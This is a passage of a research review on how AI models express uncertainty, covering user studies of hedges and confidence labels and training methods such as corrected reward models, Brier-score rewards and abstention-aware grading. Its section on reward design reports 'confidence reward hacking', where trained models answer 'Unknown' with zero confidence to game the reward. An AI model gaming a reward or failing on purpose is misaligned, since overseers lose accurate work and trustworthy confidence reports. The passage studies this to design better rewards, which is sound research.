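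In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers gave the lowest probabilities to answers that began "I am not sure", higher ones to "I am somewhat sure" and the highest to "I am sure". They were also more confident after long explanations than short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and the marker. The long explanations for GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, and the marker-only versions about nine.

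The extra text didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the marker alone, and the statistical test favoured no difference between the two. A long explanation raises readers' confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, so it can partly offset a hedge. This is a problem for chatbots, which often put a single "I think" before several paragraphs of text.

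Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. They kept only the answers whose wording happened to match that confidence, such as "not sure" for low confidence and "somewhat sure" for medium. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as expected if readers follow the wording. In the actual experiment, however, readers saw markers that were unrelated to the model's confidence. People who used a well-calibrated model for longer might learn to follow its markers more closely, as Marvin's players did.

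The benefit of following markers depends heavily on how good they are. Under the game's scoring, a player who follows perfectly calibrated wording gains 50 points from 100 answers, half of which are right. The 2023 models that Zhou and colleagues tested were much less helpful. In 100 of their answers, about 20 had a confidence phrase, and 53% of those were right. Relying on just those 20 answers would earn

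$$20 \times (0.53 - 0.47) = 1.2 \text{ points}$$

Relying on every answer would lose about ten points, because the models were right only about 45% of the time. The example shows why good performance with an ideal Marvin isn't evidence that real markers helped anyone.

### Trust before and after readers learn the truth

Warren and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. In June 2025, each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong in ways that could matter. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times the correct one.

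The researchers compared answers with no indicator to answers with one of five indicators: a label for high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), a set of source icons, or source icons combined with confident or doubtful wording. The last is closest to ordinary markers. The confident version of the plant answer began with a claim that experts agreed, while the doubtful version included a warning that few sources gave the same instructions.

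Before learning whether an answer was right, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. This difference is very small, since the ratings might have differed by about two points if people had taken 85% and 30% literally as probabilities. In the same analysis, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so correctness mattered just as little at this stage.

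Then the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one, and the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Warren and colleagues say the indicators' effects disappeared. That result is a weak criticism of markers, which are meant to help readers before they know whether an answer is right. The test also combined high-confidence and low-confidence versions of each indicator, so a rise in trust from one and a drop from the other could have cancelled out.

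A separate analysis compared high and low confidence directly. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones, and the difference depended on whether the answer was right. The researchers suggest that people judge a confident error more harshly because it breaks the expectation the indicator created, which is consistent with the trivia game. But people who saw high confidence also started out more positive, so some of their larger drop may have just brought them to a level similar to the other group's.

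The interviews that preceded the experiment suggest one reason for the weak response. The eight participants, all under 30, had different ideas of what a model's "confidence" meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely it followed a source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. She would then see no reason to check even if the phrase was meant to convey a remaining chance of error.

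### Advice in place of "I don't know"

AI answers can also make readers less willing to admit that they don't know something. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that a small model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

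In the first experiment, people who could consult the model left 6% of questions unanswered, compared with 36% for people who couldn't. In a replication with prepared responses, the figures were 3% and 44%. The remaining experiments added stakes for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
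|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, with confidence ratings | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request, with confidence ratings | 10 cents | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, reminders of the stakes | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, reminders of the stakes | 10 cents | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically | 10 cents | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

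People with AI gave fewer right answers in total than people without it, so many must have dropped a correct guess for the model's wrong suggestion. Only one or two of the 18 prepared responses contained an acceptable answer, so someone who copied them every time would be right about 6% to 11% of the time. When there were no stakes, people with AI were right about that often.

People with AI were also much more confident in their own answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 76, compared with 30 for people without AI, when there were no stakes, and 74 compared with 38 when there were. Stakes made people request the AI's help slightly less often and improved their answers when they had it, but people with AI still declined far fewer questions than people without it.

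Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who has found AI useful on other questions might reasonably expect it to be right about films, and the researchers found that leading models often answered most of these questions correctly. The experiments show what happens when people follow a normally sensible habit of relying on AI and the advice is unreliable, but not how often they would give up their own doubt if the advice were usually right.

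The researchers didn't vary the hedges, either. Nearly all the prepared responses were plain statements, such as one that Asenath, a character in *Joseph: King of Dreams*, has a pet falcon. The results therefore fit the trivia game's finding that readers treat plain statements as confident, but it remains unknown whether more readers would have kept their own "I don't know" answers if the response had been "I'm not sure, but maybe a falcon." The coding could also hide some remaining doubt, because a participant who wrote "green?" counted as having answered.

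Hedging may also help explain differences between human and AI advice. In a 2025 persuasion experiment, human advisers hedged about 40% more than language models did. If readers follow people's hedges as they followed Marvin's, the models would have an advantage even when their information was no better. But human and AI advisers differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate any effect of hedging. That would require giving readers the same arguments with and without hedges.

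### From paid tasks to ordinary use

Markers had the largest effects in the most artificial tasks. In the trivia game, where people saw only the opening words of an answer, they relied on answers with confidence phrases about 80 percentage points more often than on answers with hedges. When people had complete medical answers and access to the internet, a hedge lowered agreement by six to 14 points. When they saw a single screenshot and had nothing to decide, their ratings differed by 0.15 points on a five-point scale between high and low confidence. These measures differ, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable, but the trivia game very likely overstates how strongly an "I think" affects someone reading a long answer at home.

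Warren and colleagues acknowledge that the screenshot experiment could err in the other direction. Its participants had no reason to examine the answer closely because nothing depended on it. People with a real problem may read more carefully, or they may be in a hurry.

The consequences of error also differ. The trivia game rewards relying on any answer that is more likely right than wrong, but a patient may do well to check even an answer with a 90% chance of being right, as in the earlier medical example. Whether a reliance rate of 90% or 10% is good therefore depends on the consequences of error, and the rates from one scoring rule don't apply to another.

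Zhou and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Rathi and colleagues all chose questions that most participants couldn't answer, which isolates the effect of the wording. But people often ask chatbots about their own work or hobbies, where they can compare an answer with what they already know, so they may need hedges less and be less influenced by them.

The participants were probably more attentive than most users. Kim and colleagues recruited experienced online workers, preferring those with a special qualification for good past work, and excluded the 38% of responses that failed their quality criteria. This screening is good practice for a clean measurement, but the careless readers it removes may be the most likely to miss a hedge.

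People's reports of their own habits are only of limited help. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they checked chatbot answers at least sometimes, but only 14 people said they always did. They mostly looked for information online or read the sources the chatbot provided. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. Yet 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice. Users may therefore want hedges on such questions but not think to ask for them, which makes a model's unprompted wording more important.

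Most of the experiments also left out conversation, showing people one fixed response per question. In ordinary use, someone who sees "I'm not sure" can ask why, and may get a firmer answer the second time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a more natural setup, in which people held five conversations with GPT-4.5 about different questions and the researchers measured how the participants' confidence changed. A similar experiment that varied the assistant's hedges could test whether a doubt expressed in the first message still affects the reader at the end of the conversation.

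Microsoft already presents first-person hedges as a way to reduce overreliance, in guidance that draws on the experiment by Kim and colleagues. It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with a system's actual users. This advice is sensible because the longest version of Marvin's game with feedback lasted only 50 rounds, and people who use the same chatbot every day have far more time to learn what its hedges mean or to stop noticing them.

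## Experiments that change the training signal

To test what causes overconfidence, researchers can change the reward, retrain the model and see whether its expressed confidence changes. This is a more direct test than comparing finished models. Most of these experiments use confidence scores instead of hedges because numbers are easier to reward automatically than phrases.

### Correcting the reward for high scores

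Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favour high confidence scores even on bad answers, tried two ways to remove this bias. Their method PPO-M retrains the reward model. They took pairs of answers in which one was clearly preferred to the other, and attached a random high score to one copy of each answer and a random low score to another. If *R* is the reward, *y*⁺ the preferred answer, *y*⁻ the rejected one, and *h* and *l* the high and low scores, the loss for each pair is

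$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y^+,h) - R(y^+,l)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R(y^-,l) - R(y^-,h)\bigr)$$

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss shrinks as the reward model gives higher scores to high confidence on the preferred answer and to low confidence on the rejected one. The loss doesn't compare the two answers with each other, so Leng and colleagues applied it to a reward model that could already rank answers.

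Their other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward it gives. A program removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward *r̂* for the remaining text, and calculates

$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

where *s* is the confidence score rescaled to between 0 and 1, and *r̄* is a running average of recent rewards. Leng and colleagues set *w* to 2, which simplifies the formula to

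$$r = \bar{r} + 2s\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})$$

The confidence score then works like the size of a bet that the answer is better than average. If the average reward is 1, an answer with a reward of 3 earns 5 points at full confidence, and an answer with a reward of −1 earns −3. At zero confidence, both earn 1.

The table shows the average results for Llama-3-8B's direct answers on six datasets. Training for each of the last three versions included some prompts that requested confidence scores.

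| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.5% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO with requests for scores | 53.8% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

PPO-M lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.08 and PPO-C lowered it by 0.13, compared with PPO that requested scores but did not correct the reward. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. This is good evidence that the reward models' bias causes some of the overconfidence. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, with ECE falling from 0.41 to 0.33 with PPO-M and 0.35 with PPO-C. When Llama-3-8B reasoned step by step on arithmetic, PPO-M lowered ECE by 0.064 and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

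But the corrected models were still very overconfident, and their scores were little better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Adding ECE to accuracy, as before, gives an estimated average confidence of nearly 100% without a correction, 92% with PPO-M and 87% with PPO-C. Most of the gain therefore came from lower confidence overall.

The formulas may explain part of this. In PPO-C, the reward is linear in *s*, so a model gets the most reward by stating full confidence when its answer is likely to be above average and zero confidence otherwise. The reward gives it no incentive to state 7 out of 10 when it has a 70% chance of being right. PPO-M also teaches only a preference for high or low confidence scores. Neither method checks whether answers are correct, so if raters preferred a false answer, the correction rewards confidence in it.

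### Removing the penalty on hedges

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. They gave each model the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", and subtracted the average activations to get a direction *p* of length 1 that represents hedging, much as Ji and colleagues did for language models. They then removed this direction from the activations *h* of any new answer, just before the model calculates its reward:

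$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The strength α controls how much of the direction is removed. Setting α to 1 removes it completely, while setting α to 1.5 reverses its sign and leaves it at half its original size.

With α at 1, all five reward models still scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions where they had ranked the unhedged answers correctly. Where they had ranked them incorrectly, they now scored hedged answers higher. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

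A separate experiment used the same technique on the labels "confidence: low", "medium" and "high", removing one direction for each. The table shows the correlation between each reward model's preferred label and whether the model had picked the right answer.

| Reward model | Unchanged | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
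| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Setting α = 1 more than doubled the correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based models. At α = 1.5, the correlation nearly disappeared in every model. For some reward models, the direction apparently contains useful information about correctness as well as the bias, so a developer would need questions with known answers to choose α.

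These results cover only the reward models. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected rewards, so it is unknown how many of its hedges a model would keep after such training, or whether it would hedge on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also depend directly on whether the answer is right. Suppose a model states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and receives −(1 − *c*)² if it is right and −*c*² if it is wrong. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

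$$-p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = -p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on *c*, and it is largest when *c* = *p*. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.21 if it states 70%, −0.25 if it states 90% and −0.30 if it states 100%. A scoring rule is called "proper" when, as here, stating the true probability gives the best expected score.

Used alone, however, this reward has a serious flaw because a model can score higher by not attempting an answer. A model that responds "Unknown" with zero confidence is always wrong but gets the maximum reward of 0. The 70% answer averages −0.21 even when that confidence is accurate.

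Adding one point for a right answer fixes this. The expected reward for honest confidence becomes *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which grows as the answer becomes more likely to be right. But doubling the Brier penalty changes the expected reward to 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model again gains by giving up on hard questions.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such rewards on three small models in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They call deliberate failure of this kind "confidence reward hacking". The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on questions that require combining several sources, some of which the researchers had removed.

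| Reward | If right | If wrong | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 1 − (1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² | −2*c*² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithm | 1 + ln *c* | ln(1 − *c*) | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | −(1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

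Accuracy mostly followed the theory. With double the Brier penalty, the model lost the largest share of its right answers on the hard questions, where giving up raises the reward most. But the same reward did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to about zero on another. Tan and colleagues found that some models trained with hackable rewards had learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

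The choice of reward also affected calibration. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident after training with a reward for correctness alone, and well calibrated when the reward also included the Brier score. The trend was similar for the other models and datasets, except for one model that often gave answers in an invalid format.

Tan and colleagues used no human preferences, so overconfidence doesn't require raters who like confident answers. Their experiment is weaker evidence that a correctness reward creates overconfidence. That reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, so training may have left the model's initial overconfidence in place. The correctness reward didn't remove that overconfidence, while a reward that scored the stated confidence did.

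### Grading that rewards guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64, but also gives 36 wrong answers. A developer who compares accuracy will choose the second model.

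Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a well-fitted base model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, will be at least about the fraction of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but right-or-wrong grading discourages that.

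*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two models on the SimpleQA questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5 mini, which declined often and made far fewer errors. The paper also tests a simple safeguard on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which each model answered twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

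The argument explains missing hedges less well than it explains why models answer when they should decline. If a grader accepts "I think it's Nouakchott" as right, the answer scores the same as it would without the hedge, and a wrong answer gets no credit either way. This kind of grading neither encourages nor discourages hedging. Hedging lowers the score only if graders sometimes treat a hedged answer as a failure to answer, as some language model judges do. Kalai and colleagues also changed how they evaluated finished models, not how they trained them, so their experiments don't directly show that grading causes the behaviour.

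Their proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and an error costs *L*, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, but if there is no penalty, it should always guess. When the instructions made clear that guessing carried no penalty, GPT-5 mini became more accurate than o4-mini, so it had previously declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

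This kind of quiz is closely related to the Brier reward. An error penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) makes *t* the threshold for answering. Suppose a model states a confidence *c*, and a program answers on its behalf in every quiz whose threshold is below *c*. If the program weights each quiz by 2(1 − *t*), the total reward is

$$\text{right: } \int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

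These are the rewards for correctness and Brier in the earlier table. Tan and colleagues prove that with any such set of non-negative weights, a model can't increase its reward by failing on purpose. A confidence score trained this way can be compared with any threshold, whereas a model's choice to answer or decline shows only whether its confidence is above one threshold.

### Warnings during reasoning

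The same reward can work in ordinary question answering. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model to state a confidence score after reasoning through a factual question. They trained the score to match the model's accuracy rather than its internal confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Rescaling the original model's scores without retraining it was less effective. In a separate comparison, 53% of wrong answers still had a confidence above one half after the best rescaling method, compared with 3% for the trained model.

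Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a special marker, the word "uncertain" in angle brackets, whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The rewards were:

| Answer | With marker | Without marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.5 | 5 |
| Wrong | 0 | −2 |

If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is 3.5*q* with the marker and 7*q* − 2 without it, so using the marker gives a higher expected reward when *q* is below about 57%. This reward scores a wrong answer higher when it carries the marker. By contrast, all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested generally scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged one.

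Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose from 18% to 29%, but much of this gain may come from better formatting. The original model gave a final answer in the required form only 59% of the time, and the trained model almost always did.

The warnings were more useful when a small classifier used the model's activations near the marker to determine whether to trigger a search for more information. Of the answers that triggered a search, 80% were wrong, and of the answers that did not, 72% were right. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.8. Someone who sees only the marker might not get the same benefit.

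The training worked on several factual datasets and on a second model family, but Guo and colleagues didn't test it on programming, in long conversations or with human readers. When software used the warnings to decide when to search, about 41% of answers matched the reference answer exactly, compared with 28% for the original model when it searched every time. The trained models had also become better at answering, so the warnings don't account for all of that gain.

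### Turning scores into hedges

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small Qwen and Llama models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The reward depended mainly on how well these scores matched the model's internal confidence, which the researchers estimated by comparing several sampled answers. Smaller parts of the reward were for accuracy, calibration and format.

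The models also had to predict how many of their own scores would match. If *F* is the actual share and *F̂* the predicted one, the accuracy of this self-assessment is

$$Z = 1 - (\hat{F} - F)^2$$

In this type of training, the model writes several answers to each question, and those with above-average rewards become more likely. When an answer's scores matched internal confidence better than average, Liu and colleagues multiplied the part of the advantage that came from this match by 1 + *Z*. For example, if 80% of the scores in such an answer match, a prediction of 80% doubles that part of the advantage, and a prediction of 20% multiplies it by 1.64.

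Finally, another language model rewrote the answers, replacing each score with a suitable hedge. The table shows a revised faithfulness score, averaged over ten datasets.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Prompted with *MetaFaith* | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Trained without self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Trained with self-assessment | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Scores rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

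The gains carried over well to new tasks. The models trained only on PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure subjects, yet their confidence scores reached at least 0.81 on every dataset, including those covering mathematics and science. Training on other datasets worked almost as well. The benefit of self-assessment is less certain, because it was large for Qwen3-8B but modest for Llama 3.1 8B.

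Better faithfulness didn't always mean a closer match with accuracy. Llama was more faithful with self-assessment than without it, but its internal confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Its Brier score, which compares the two and is better when lower, improved from 0.33 to 0.26 with self-assessment and to 0.20 without it.

People who compared the rewritten hedges with those from an earlier training method preferred the rewritten ones in at least 95% of comparisons for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability to the context. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether people relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

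Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, skip training the model and correct its wording afterwards, aiming at accuracy. They estimate the confidence *μ* of an answer from its wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 samples. They then adjust it with a curve fitted to questions with known answers:

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(a \ln\tfrac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b\bigr)$$

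If *a* were 0.5 and *b* were −1, for example, a confidence of 90% would become about 52%. A program looks up five hedges whose usual meaning is close to the new value, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer. Giving the rewriting model this list worked better than giving it only the number, and much better than asking the original model to hedge.

The adjustment also transferred between datasets. The table shows the average reduction in ECE across five models when the confidence estimate came from agreement among samples.

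| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Two of the corrections worked better on a dataset they weren't fitted to than the correction that was fitted to it. Yeh and colleagues explain that fitting to a dataset with strong overconfidence produces a stronger correction, which helps on other datasets as long as the model is overconfident there too. On a subject where the model was underconfident, the same correction would make its wording worse.

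Three small language models, not people, read the rewritten answers. The same three had set the meanings of the hedges in the list. Yeh and colleagues checked them against human ratings, but testing the answers with the same models wouldn't reveal any misreading of a phrase that the models share.

### The risk of hedging everything

A model could meet some of these targets by hedging every answer identically, since this can bring ECE to zero without showing readers which answers to check.

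Rewarding both correctness and a good Brier score discourages this. For an answer with probability *p* of being right and stated confidence *c*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*c* − *p*)². Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance. Stating the true probabilities earns an average of 0.45, while stating 60% every time earns 0.36. To get the higher reward, the model needs some internal sign of which answers are doubtful. Without one, its best option is to state 60% for every answer.

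The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that their model learned to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 35.8%. If it had stated 35.8% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.358 × 0.642, or 0.23. Its actual Brier score was 0.166, which is better, so its confidence scores contained information about which answers were right. Yeh and colleagues' adjustment can't add such information, because with a positive *a* it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. If the original estimate ranks answers poorly, the adjusted wording is more cautious but no better at showing which answers are likely to be wrong.

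Hedging almost every answer can still be appropriate. A model that is right only a third of the time on hard questions should sound doubtful about most of them. But it needs to express several degrees of doubt, because a reader who sees "I think" on every answer may soon ignore it.

Developers can also choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. One reward that Tan and colleagues tested gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence. When the true chance of being right is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 points and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05, whereas the Brier reward falls by 0.04 in both cases. This could suit medical questions, where trusting a wrong answer does more harm than checking a right one. However, on the easier problems in one mathematics dataset, Qwen2.5-3B got 33% right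 after training with this reward, compared with 53% after training on correctness alone. In theory, failing those problems does not raise the expected reward, so the drop may reflect unstable training.
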